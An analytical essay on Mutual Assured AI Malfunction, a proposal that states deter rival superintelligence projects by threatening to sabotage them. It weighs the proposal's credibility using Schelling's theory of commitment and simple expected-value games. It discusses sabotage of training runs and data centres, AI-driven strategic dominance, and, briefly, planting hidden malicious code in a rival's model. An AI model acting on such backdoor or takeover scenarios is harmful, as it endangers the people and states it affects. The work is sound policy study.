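# Commitment and risk-based threats in strategies that deter superintelligence projects by sabotage

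## What does a strategy of deterrence by sabotage threaten?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that compete to develop artificial intelligence. A state that sought lasting dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and this expectation is meant to keep the state from trying. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, introduced the term in the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Deterrence is one of the paper's three parts, along with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and keeping the United States competitive.

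Superintelligence here means AI that is vastly better than the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task, including weapons design and AI research. The acronym MAIM alludes to the Cold War's MAD (mutual assured destruction), and the proposal borrows most of its vocabulary from that period.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

*Grand Strategy* (McCallion, 2025), an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, defines deterrence as holding coercive means in reserve to convince an adversary not to take an unwanted action. Its two main kinds are denial, which convinces the adversary that the action will fail, and punishment, which convinces it that the action will leave it worse off even if it succeeds.

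Car theft shows the difference between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, uses a secured car to illustrate denial. Anti-theft devices make a theft less likely to succeed, so the thief tries another car. An owner who promises to prosecute is relying on punishment. Breaking the window is the red line, the act that brings the response. The owner's capability is the camera footage and a working police force. He may lack the will, since prosecuting may take days in court over a stolen radio. If the thief guesses that he won't bother, the threat fails even though the camera works. Credibility is the thief's belief that the owner both can and will follow through.

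A threat must also come with a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. McCallion takes this point from Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose books of the 1960s shaped the theory of threats. "One more step and I'll shoot" deters only if the listener believes that stopping will save him. Under MAIM, a state that holds back from superintelligence must likewise be able to trust its rivals to leave its ordinary AI work alone.

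McCallion also distinguishes deterrence from compellence, which is a threat meant to make someone act. A warning against a project that nobody has begun is deterrence. If the project is already running, the same warning is compellence, and it is harder to get a government to stop publicly under threat than to keep it from starting.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, lists the conditions for deterrence. The target must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line, and the deterrer must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The deterrer must be credibly able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened loss must outweigh the expected gain, and the target must be responsive to losses and gains.

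### What MAIM would have states do

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a plain-language summary of the paper, a state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and endangers everybody if it loses control. Rivals have a reason to interfere in both cases.

The dangerous step, on this account, is intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI systems do AI research and build their successors. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that would suddenly have 100,000 world-class ones, working around the clock at 100 times human speed. A lead of a few months could then become one that nobody can close.

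Against such a project the paper sets out an escalation ladder, that is, responses in order of severity:

1. Espionage. An intelligence service finds out what the rival is building and how far along it is.
2. Covert sabotage. Someone quietly degrades a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Overt cyberattack. The deterrer visibly disables a data centre or the power supply it depends on.
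4. Physical strikes. The deterrer attacks the data centre itself.
5. Wider hostilities. The deterrer threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

The strategy mostly threatens denial. Every step up to the physical strike aims to make the project fail or to delay it. MIRI observes that the highest step of escalation becomes punishment, because the target could then lose assets unrelated to AI.

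Unlike a single massive threat, a ladder of escalating measures gives the target a chance to back down at each rung, and it lets a deterrer that is unsure what will work try milder measures before severe ones. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, add that early interventions show rising discomfort and a readiness to go further. Hendrycks plainly prefers the lower rungs. He told Frazier and colleagues that the deterrent should be credible and "minimally escalatory", and that he thought physical strikes would be unnecessary.

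The paper also proposes that each side's readiness to sabotage be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. This is meant to prevent misreading. A government whose data centre goes dark during a crisis has to decide whether this is a limited act against one AI project or the start of a general attack, and it will judge better if both sides agreed beforehand on what such an act means. For the same purpose, states would build data centres far from population centres, much as nuclear planners came to prefer military targets over cities, and would let each other see some of what the data centres are doing.

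### Prediction and advice

It is easy to read MAIM as one claim when it is really a prediction with some advice attached.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage rivals' superintelligence projects. It says the AI powers are already in a condition of MAIM, arguing that the motive for sabotage is strong and the means exist. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

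Hendrycks and Schmidt are less consistent about when MAIM begins. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the TIME op-ed that accompanied the paper, they write that they expect MAIM to "become the default regime" as nations wake up to the possibility. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not claim China was then discussing anything of the kind. MIRI's essay, published a month after the paper, ends with the question of why nobody had yet observed threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. The claim is easiest to defend in a conditional form, in which governments will have strong reasons to interfere if they come to believe that a rival is close to superintelligence. That is plausible, but weaker than the claim that a deterrence regime already exists.

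Proponents advise states to make the threat openly and organise it well. The op-ed says the United States "must make clear" that a rival's destabilising project will provoke retaliation, and that it should expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of foreign AI programs. Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend verification, talks between the powers to clarify red lines, and restraint in hardening one's own projects against sabotage.

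Proponents of MAIM use the prediction to defend the advice. When critics object that sabotage could start a war, they answer that this risk comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, so escalation ladders and talks can only make a bad situation more stable. This reply is persuasive to the extent that the prediction is right, but someone can accept the prediction and still reject the advice. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, call nearly the same situation "Threat of Sabotage". They grant that the threat alone might be enough to keep AI progress slow, but they rate the risk of war in that world as high and prefer an internationally agreed halt.

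The distinction matters for credibility because the prediction is a claim about states' will to act. If states would sabotage a rival's project, a threat to do so needs little support, and the target will believe it for the same reasons that make it true. If they would hesitate, governments that follow the advice would be threatening something they may not do.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

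Under MAD, each side can absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, a capability strategists call a secure second strike. A side has to carry out its threat only after it has been attacked.

The act threatened under MAIM comes earlier than the one threatened under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAD as built around retaliation and MAIM as preemption, which they compare to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. The op-ed uses the word "retaliation" loosely on this point. Strategists usually reserve "preemption" for a first strike against an imminent attack and use "prevention" for a strike against a more distant danger. Sabotage of a project that might yield superintelligence in a year looks more like prevention.

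A government under MAD can wait, because missiles on submarines survive the attack they exist to answer. A state that threatens sabotage has less time. The strategy assumes that a state with superintelligence might be able to neutralise its rivals' weapons, so a deterrer that waits until the project has succeeded may have nothing left to threaten with. How long it can wait is disputed. MIRI worries that a recursion could run too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years.

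The deterrer also has to move first. A leader who orders sabotage under MAIM attacks a country that has not used force, based on intelligence about a research program, whereas a leader who retaliates after a nuclear attack has already lost cities. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, and that norms will adapt once security officials understand what superintelligence would mean. They may be right, but a deterrer would need those norms in place before the crisis, and in 2025 they conceded that building superintelligence was not yet widely regarded as a grave escalation.

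A threat of sabotage also needs a trigger. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. A missile launch is a discrete event, whereas research moves gradually from AI-assisted to autonomous. How precise a red line has to be is one of the main disputes about MAIM.

MAIM threatens far less damage than MAD, since the middle of its escalation ladder puts a project at risk rather than whole societies. A milder threat is easier to believe, but the damage is also easier for the target to tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja also hold that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the prospect of sabotage discourages investment whoever the saboteur is. This seems right for the risk of losing the project, but it fits badly with their other idea that early sabotage sends a message about a line, because a target that mistakes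 the damage for an engineering fault receives no message.

MAD and MAIM both need mutual vulnerability, but MAD needs populations that missile defences cannot protect, while MAIM needs AI projects that rivals can see into and disrupt. Barnett and Scher point out that this leaves a narrow range for security, which has to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and weak enough for a rival state to get in. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect MAIM to last as long as MAD has. They want it to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

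### The puzzle

If a target crosses the line despite the threat and the deterrer finds out, the deterrer must choose between sabotaging the project and doing nothing. Sabotage may provoke counter-sabotage against the deterrer's AI industry, economic reprisals, or war with a nuclear-armed state, and MIRI estimates that sabotage may only delay the project. Doing nothing has no immediate downside. A target can anticipate this choice, and if it concludes that the deterrer would back down, it has no reason to heed the threat.

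Cold War planners knew this problem. McCallion asks why an American president should have been willing to risk Washington to defend Berlin. MAIM's threat is more credible in one respect, because the deterrer is protecting itself and not an ally. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this when they say that powerful nations would see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. But leaders deciding whether to sabotage a project would be weighing an uncertain catastrophe, months away and predicted by disputed forecasts, against a risk of war that begins the same day.

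Threats of sabotage become harder to believe as they escalate. Great powers certainly spy on each other's laboratories, and a threat of quiet interference is easy to believe because carrying it out involves little risk. Credibility becomes a serious problem when quiet interference fails to stop a determined state, and the deterrer must either do something visible and dangerous or stop escalating.

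*Superintelligence Strategy* asks for clear escalation ladders but specifies no mechanism that binds a government to follow them. Its supporting measures all concern information and safety: what each side knows, where data centres are located, and how particular acts should be interpreted. Hendrycks and Khoja write that transparency could help states "credibly commit" to earlier red lines. Transparency would let a deterrer see that a rival had crossed a line and make it harder for the deterrer to plead ignorance. But a president with proof of the violation could still choose to do nothing, and the rival would know that.

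## Would a state carry out the threat without having bound itself?

If sabotage would serve a president's country better than inaction once a rival had crossed the line, the rival can expect an attack even if it knows he is free to do nothing. He would not need to bind himself. The credibility of MAIM therefore depends first on what the deterring state would prefer at that point.

### Warnings and threats

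In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) defined a threat as a claim that, if the other side misbehaves, one will do what one "would manifestly prefer not to do" at that point. A landowner who tells a trespasser he will call the police is saying what it would be in his interest to do, since the call takes little effort and gets rid of the trespasser. A landowner who says he will shoot is claiming that he would do something he would almost certainly rather avoid. Schelling suggested calling the first statement a "warning" and the second a "threat".

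A threat needs a commitment behind it. In Schelling's example, a man tells his companion to shut a window or he will set off an explosion that kills them both. The companion has no reason to believe him unless the man has somehow left himself no choice. A warning benefits both sides, because it tells the listener something true before he makes a mistake that both would regret. It needs only evidence that the speaker would have a motive to act, though Schelling added that this can be hard to show. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over MAIM, notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence, so Washington might mistake a sincere one for a bluff.

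Schelling also rejected the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's suggestion that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the threatened party more than the threatener. He answered that the listener only needs to know whether the speaker would carry out the threat. For MAIM, then, showing that sabotage and its aftermath would damage America more than China, or the reverse, settles little. The threat's credibility depends on whether the deterrer would prefer sabotage to doing nothing once its rival had crossed the line.

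In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling suggested that threats to defend the homeland are credible even if unspoken, while a government has to work to make other threats credible. He called this a very tentative first approximation. Nobody doubts that American troops would defend California, he wrote, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. Similarly, when Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had stayed up recalculating whether this was wise, whereas declaring war over Poland was a policy decision.

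MAIM falls between California and France, since the deterrer would be defending itself, but by attacking a country that had not used force. Schelling discussed a similar case. He wrote that a nation on the verge of an "absolutely potent surprise-attack weapon" may have reason to renounce it unilaterally, to forestall a desperate last-minute attack by an enemy that still has a chance. He assumed the enemy might attack without having committed itself beforehand. But that enemy knows what the weapon is and what it would do, while a government watching a foreign AI project knows neither for certain.

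### When sabotage pays

A small game with arbitrary units shows how much depends on that uncertainty. A government learns of a rival's project and puts the chance that it is as dangerous as feared at r. If it is that dangerous and succeeds, the government loses A. Sabotage would stop the project with probability q, but the government would lose s by attempting it, including losses from any retaliation by the rival.

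If the government does nothing, it loses r × A on average. If it sabotages the project, it pays s for certain and still expects to lose (1 − q) × r × A, because sabotage sometimes fails. Sabotage is therefore the better choice when

s < q × r × A.

Suppose A is 30, s is 2 and q is 0.5. A government that puts r at 0.5 expects sabotage to save it 7.5, which is more than s, so it acts. A government that puts r at 0.1 expects to save only 1.5, so it holds back. The expected saving equals s when r is about 0.13. If a government puts r above that figure, its statement that it will sabotage the project is a warning in Schelling's sense. If it puts r lower, the statement is a threat, and a rival who can do this calculation will not believe it unless the government has bound itself to act.

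In a real project r and q would change over time, and probably in opposite directions. Evidence of danger accumulates as the project advances. Meanwhile the developers protect their systems better and can copy a finished model to other sites, so sabotage becomes less likely to work. With A and s unchanged, the game might run like this:

| Stage of the project | r | q | Average loss averted (q × r × A) | Cost (s) | Does the deterrer act? |
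|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with its aim unclear | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| Middle, with strong evidence of danger | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 2 | Yes |
| Late, with the system nearly complete and well protected | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 2 | No |

Early in a project, the deterrer has too little reason to act, and the target can tell. Late in the project, the deterrer is nearly sure of the danger but can no longer do much about it. A deterrer that has not bound itself is therefore credible only between these stages, and that period may be short or may not exist.

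According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which on the whole favours deterrence over a race, AI-driven progress in monitoring may make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If projects also came to resist cyberattack, deterrence would rest on missiles alone, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. In the game, q would fall towards zero for the measures with low s, and the only measure left would have a very high s.

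A deterrer can try to act earlier, when sabotage is easier. Abecassis, in MIRI's essay, recommends red lines around advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of computing power in data centres, long before anyone automates AI research. Rivals could monitor such lines more easily, and denying someone hardware is easier than spoiling their research. A high enough q can make up for a low r. With r at 0.1, the government in the example acts once sabotage works more than two times in three. But the attack would then fall on chip plants or data centres that also serve the ordinary economy, so s would rise too, and the deterrer would have to justify the attack with weaker evidence of danger than it would have later.

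The decision to carry out the threat depends on the deterrer's own estimate of r, which the target can only guess. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. A deterrer may therefore not notice the danger, and a target may not realise how alarmed the deterrer is. If Beijing privately put r at 0.5 but Washington thought Beijing put it at 0.1, Washington would continue towards a sabotage campaign that it could have avoided. Better information would correct this mistake, and MAIM's proposals for talks and transparency do address it, but they don't help a deterrer whose estimate really is 0.1.

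### Is survival motive enough?

Hendrycks and Khoja think A is large enough that a state would carry out the threat without having bound itself. They argue that the deterrer's survival is at stake and that promises of restraint would not reassure it. American promises of peaceful use, for instance, would not reassure Russia. In the game, raising A from 30 to 300 lowers the r at which the government acts to about 0.013, so almost any serious suspicion would be enough for it to act.

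Hendrycks and Khoja add that states already have agencies that could carry out the sabotage. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and cyber commands prepare attacks on it even when little is at stake, so neither would "need much excuse" to turn to AI data centres. Many analysts in the American security establishment know the arguments about superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it prudent to assume that Chinese analysts are just as alert. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) for the American research organisation RAND, had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reject the description of sabotage as aggression and call the threats self-defence. A government that agreed with them would, like Churchill, not need to bind itself in advance.

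But s can grow along with A. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American domination through AI to the risk of nuclear war. If A is 300 but the prospect of escalation raises s from 2 to 20, the tipping point for r returns to its original 0.13. Existential stakes put sabotage in a state's own interest only if they are much larger than the stakes of the war it might start. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the stakes of superintelligence are enormous, but they say less about how a leader would compare them with a nuclear exchange.

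Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a government would ever judge r high enough. It would have to accept that superintelligence can bring domination and be very confident that this particular project was about to achieve it. That confidence is hard to reach if the government's own AI industry is close behind, and in 2025 they estimated that China was about six months behind. China could steal the finished model to avoid being outmatched. A missile strike on a data centre would also be unacceptable under current norms.

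In a comment on Wildeford's article, a defender of the paper accepted much of this and restated the claim more carefully. The commenter argued that the gap in capabilities is what endangers a state, so a state confident that the gap would stay small would have less reason to sabotage anything short of an intelligence recursion. The commenter counted stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, since it also narrows the gap. This version of the argument is better, but it makes a state's willingness to carry out the threat depend on a forecast of how fast recursion would go.

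Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND commentators, thinks the forecast is wrong. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to come in a thousand small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with no single moment at which one side could impose hegemony. He adds that, by most reports, Chinese experts did not then see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. If he is right, r never gets high enough. He also thinks q is low, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and he concludes that MAIM's threat "just isn't credible". He concedes that all this could change if a single profound threshold appeared and one side had to confront the possibility of strategic defeat. Much of his disagreement with Hendrycks and Khoja is therefore about whether to expect a sudden jump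 in AI progress, and they could still agree on how a government would respond to one.

The escalation ladder is supposed to ease doubts about will, since early sabotage shows a readiness to go further, and both Abecassis and Delaney think it might. But the lower rungs seem to prove less than this. Suppose that quiet interference with a training run has a cost of 0.2 and a 0.1 chance of stopping the project. With A at 30, it is worthwhile for any government that puts r above 0.07. If all quieter methods have failed and only a missile strike is left, with a cost of 10 and a 0.8 chance of success, the strike is worthwhile only above an r of about 0.42. A target that detects the interference learns that its rival is at least mildly worried. It learns very little about whether the rival would launch the strike, because a government with an r between 0.07 and 0.42 would also find interference worthwhile,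 but not the strike.

Sabotage that is easy to carry out also deters badly because the target may gain nothing by complying. If intelligence services routinely interfere with rival AI projects, as Hendrycks and Khoja's account of the services' mandate seems to suggest, the target suffers the interference whether or not it attempts a recursion. It will certainly expect the sabotage, but it has no reason to behave differently because of it.

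### Is a believed threat enough?

Suppose that the deterrer's will is beyond doubt. The target now has to decide whether to go ahead with a project that its rival will certainly attack. Let the target gain G if the project succeeds and lose c if sabotage stops it, and count the value of staying out as zero. If the target goes ahead, it can expect

(1 − q) × G − q × c.

Suppose the target gains G = 20 if sabotage fails and loses c = 5 if it works, and the probability that it works is q = 0.5. The expected gain is 10 and the expected loss is 2.5, so the target races for a net expected gain of 7.5, even though it fully believes the warning. Sabotage would have to work more than 80 percent of the time to deter it.

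Rehman and colleagues argue that deterrence is harder than this, because a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys. In the game above, a state lost nothing by staying out. If staying out also means losing c, the state will go ahead whenever (1 − q) × (G + c) > 0. This is true if sabotage has any chance of failing, so only sabotage that is certain to succeed would deter the state.

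The evidence on q does not suggest certainty. Abecassis points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good version. Code that destroys hardware would have to work on machines of different makes run by different organisations, and operators could cut the power before it reached them all. Even Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has followed, people playing the governments of the United States and China commonly sabotage each other in secret, and both sides keep advancing, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is small. The players were also not governments, but these games are among the few direct observations of how people behave in this position.

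Mazarr argues that a believable threat may also lead the target to speed up, because a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent the attack.

A deterrer facing a determined target could threaten greater harm. If c rose to 25, the target in the example would expect to lose 2.5 by racing and would stay out. Sabotaging the project alone is unlikely to do that much harm, and MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on attacks on unrelated assets or on general hostilities. But such attacks would also hurt the deterrer more. If they raise s from 2 to 10, a government that puts r at 0.5 expects them to save it only 7.5, so it no longer wants to carry them out. The larger punishment would deter the target if the target believed the threat, but the harm to the deterrer makes the threat less believable. A government could avoid this problem by attaching a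 penalty to its own retreat, or by threatening a risk of the larger disaster instead of the disaster itself.

The best of Hendrycks and Khoja's several replies is to tie sabotage to especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, in order to push the target towards safer ones. A target rarely has to choose between racing and giving up AI altogether. Suppose that a slower path would bring the target 12 without any sabotage. Going ahead with the recursion is still worth 7.5, so the target now prefers the slower path, and sabotage need only succeed about a third of the time to produce this result. A modest and uncertain threat can therefore move a rival to a safer method, even though it could not make the rival give up AI. However, the target must trust that the slower path will be left alone, and routine sabotage of ordinary projects would undermine that trust.

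They also say that a target which races anyway must spend heavily to protect itself, leaving less for research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. This is true, but it describes how MAIM might be useful after deterrence has failed, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that the proposals can help even if a rival races in spite of them. Delaney suggests another way sabotage could work without stopping a project. China might plant hidden malicious code in an American model, or just claim to have done so, and the United States could then no longer trust the model with military tasks. Such doubts would lower G directly.

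The argument that a state loses as much by halting as by being sabotaged also assumes that it halts alone. *Against racing to AGI* lists a slowdown on both sides as an advantage of mutual deterrence, and Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably accept limits on its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown. A state loses far less by halting if its rival halts too. But then the arrangement relies heavily on a promise, and each government has to believe in the other's restraint as firmly as in its readiness to attack.

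Finally, leaders do not always maximise expected value. Abecassis grants that this may favour MAIM, since a cautious government might decline a gamble that looks good on average if it could lose a huge investment or start a war. But he adds that fear of subjugation could make leaders reckless, and that a government might let private companies press on because it is afraid to disturb its own chance of winning. The RAND critics have since proposed ways to reduce such fears. Mazarr suggests formal commitments not to attack the other side's AI progress and measures to make society more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry better able to absorb an attack.

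### Delaney's estimate

Few people in this debate have put numbers on their beliefs. Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has done so for the case where the United States leads and China does the sabotaging. He chose this case for simplicity and notes that the same logic applies to other pairs of rivals.

He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that either the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will take actions that delay American AI development by at least six months. If it takes them, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, his estimate of the chance that MAIM comes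 about in practice.

Delaney describes the three claims as largely independent, but his calculation doesn't require independence, because he states each credence on the condition that the earlier claims hold. His definitions matter more. On his own terms, a six-month delay requires only that China expects disempowerment and then acts, and the chance of both is 42 percent. The 25 percent also includes American acquiescence. His definition counts only delays caused by attacks, so the estimate excludes cases where the threat alone deters the United States. He recognises that Washington might decline to race if it foresaw the whole sequence, but the multiplication doesn't include this possibility. His figure is best read as an estimate of the chance that China will use sabotage to force the United States to slow down.

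A six-month delay is also a modest standard. If China was about six months behind in 2025, as Wildeford and Delaney wrote, that delay would roughly have closed the gap, which might be all China wanted. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, hope to gain years.

Readers of Delaney's review disagreed with his estimates in both directions. One gave a 90 percent chance that China would be alarmed and, if it was, a 95 percent chance of milder sabotage but perhaps 20 percent of direct strikes. This reader reasoned that milder sabotage would extend what Beijing already does in cyberspace, while an attack on American soil would break long-standing norms. Another reader thought 70 percent was too high for alarm alone, arguing that China's ageing leaders would find the idea of disempowerment outlandish and that the heads of Chinese technology companies could always assure them the country was only slightly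 behind.

The gap between 95 and 20 percent is consistent with the game, in which a strike needs a much higher r than quiet interference. Delaney puts Chinese action at 60 percent for a different reason. He finds the strategic case for sabotage strong but thinks a government may find it "psychologically and institutionally difficult" to begin. A leader who expected to hesitate in this way, despite good reasons to act, would have a motive to arrange the response in advance.

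## How can a government tie its own hands?

A leader who expects to hesitate can arrange in advance to be worse off if he does. Schelling (1956) gave the classic account in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He argued that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of his own freedom. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and that he kept seeing it in practice during the five years he then spent on Marshall Plan and military negotiations.

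### Why fewer options can help

In Schelling's example, a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. If the man says he won't go above $16,000, the seller can wait. But suppose the man makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying, so the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

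The bet fails if the buyer can get out of it. The seller might find the third party and offer him a small sum to release the buyer. Schelling noted that betting with many people would make this harder, because the seller would have to persuade them all. The bet also fails if the seller doesn't know about it. If the seller has already committed to accepting no less than $19,000, the buyer's bet guarantees that there will be no sale. A commitment therefore has to be hard to undo, visible to the other side, and in place before the other side chooses.

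Undoing a commitment is a bigger problem with a deterrent threat because, as Schelling pointed out, both sides have an interest in finding a way out once the threat has failed. He concluded that the threatener should leave itself as little discretion as possible, since a loophole the target can see weakens the threat beforehand. Under MAIM, once a rival had crossed the red line, both governments would have reason to say that the line was somewhere else.

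In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling described how governments might bind themselves. The oldest method is to burn the bridge behind one's own army, so that the enemy can't hope the army will retreat. Chiang Kai-shek did something like this when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island close to the Chinese mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so he had to defend the island, and the United States probably had to help him.

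A government can commit itself by stationing a tripwire force where an attack would kill its soldiers. About 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but no president could have treated their deaths as a local matter. A government can also stake its reputation. Schelling read the 1955 Formosa resolution, in which Congress backed the defence of Taiwan, as a public ceremony meant to make retreat intolerably embarrassing. He warned that such resolutions would carry less weight if Congress passed one for every small piece of the world.

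A government can also let someone with different incentives decide whether to carry out a threat. A motorist who threatens to sue over a dented car may not bother, but his insurance company has more reason to, because it must protect its reputation in later claims. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise if there was an armed attack, even without a government order, and to assume that any order to stop was false.

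Scholars dispute how far governments really used these methods. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that leaders dislike losing the ability to stay out of the wrong war, and that they avoid binding themselves or do it as loosely as they can. Schelling noted that when the administration asked Congress for permission to station army divisions in Europe, it said explicitly that their purpose was to make American involvement automatic. Reiter holds that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents there to tie their own hands. Both claims could be true, because an argument made to persuade Congress need not be the president's own motive. In *Tripped Up About Tripwires*, a War on the Rocks podcast episode, Reiter and the political scientist Paul Poast also argue that small tripwire forces do not deter.

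### A penalty for backing down

The buyer's $5,000 has an equivalent in the sabotage game. With the likelihood of danger r, the loss A, the chance of successful sabotage q and its cost s as before, let k be the penalty the government pays if it has promised to respond and does nothing. Inaction now costs r × A + k. Sabotage still costs s + (1 − q) × r × A. The government therefore acts when

s < q × r × A + k.

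Early in the project, sabotage averts an average loss of 1.5 at a cost of 2, so any penalty k above 0.5 makes the threat credible. Late in the project, when sabotage averts only 1.35, k must exceed 0.65. A missile strike that costs 10 and works 80 percent of the time requires a larger penalty. If all quieter methods have failed and the government puts r at 0.3, the strike averts an average loss of 7.2, so k must exceed 2.8.

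The penalty for breaking a promise to attack must be even larger if the government has a milder option. Suppose it has threatened a broad attack on unrelated assets, painful enough to deter a determined target. The deterrer would lose 10 by carrying out the attack and avert a loss of 7.5, so a penalty of 3 makes attacking better than doing nothing. But with ordinary sabotage, which has the same chance of success, it would lose only 2. Even with the penalty added, it would lose 5 less than with the broad attack, so only a penalty above 8 would make the broad attack the better choice. A leader who has threatened something severe can usually do something milder and present it as a response.

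Binding is also risky. If the early government binds itself and the rival goes ahead anyway, the government must carry out sabotage it would rather have skipped, and it loses 3.5 on average instead of 3. If the threat works, it loses nothing, so binding is worthwhile as long as the threat has better than a one in seven chance of working. The broad attack requires a higher chance. If r is 0.5 and the rival goes ahead, a free government would use ordinary sabotage and lose 9.5 on average, while one bound to the broad attack would lose 17.5. Binding would then be worthwhile only if the threat worked more than about 46 percent of the time.

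A large enough penalty would also solve the problem that the target can't see the deterrer's private estimate of r. If k is greater than s, the deterrer will act at any value of r, even if it privately believes that the project is harmless. A false alarm could therefore lead to an attack that nobody wanted.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) drew the standard distinction in political science between two kinds of such signals. A leader ties his hands by creating a penalty that he suffers only if he fails to follow through, and he sinks costs by spending resources at the start, for example by mobilising troops. The penalty k ties the deterrer's hands. Sunk costs give the deterrer no new reason to sabotage, because the money is gone whether or not it does so.

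A sunk cost can still reveal what the government believes. A government that puts r at 0.5 loses 9.5 on average if the project goes ahead, and one that puts r at 0.1 loses 3. If a visible expenditure of 5 on surveillance and cyber forces would persuade the rival to stop, only the more alarmed government would think it worthwhile. The rival can therefore infer from the spending which kind of government it faces.

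In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, even though this makes war more likely once the other side has challenged them. Reiter thinks that real leaders generally sink costs instead, because this leaves them free to stay out of a war. Fearon's result is about which signal would serve leaders better under his assumptions, while Reiter's claim is about the historical record since 1945.

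Many signals both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising an army costs money at once and also raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. Bluffing is possible in his model, unlike in those with only one kind of signal. Preparing for sabotage would resemble mobilisation. If better intelligence about a rival's data centres raised q from 0.5 to 0.7, early sabotage would avert 2.1 at a cost of 2, and the government would act even without a penalty for backing down. A government that wants to be believed might therefore do better to improve its ability to sabotage than to vow to use it, provided that the rival learns of the improvement.

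### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

The most studied source of k is the leader's own public. In a 1994 article, Fearon modelled a crisis as a contest in which two leaders escalate in front of their domestic audiences, and each step increases the political damage they would suffer by backing down, which he called an audience cost. Leaders who can create larger audience costs can signal resolve more convincingly, and Fearon argued that democracies are better at this because voters can remove a leader. By this reasoning, Washington could make a more credible public threat than Beijing could. Jessica Weeks disputed this in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), arguing that in many autocracies the elites around a leader can also punish him for backing down.

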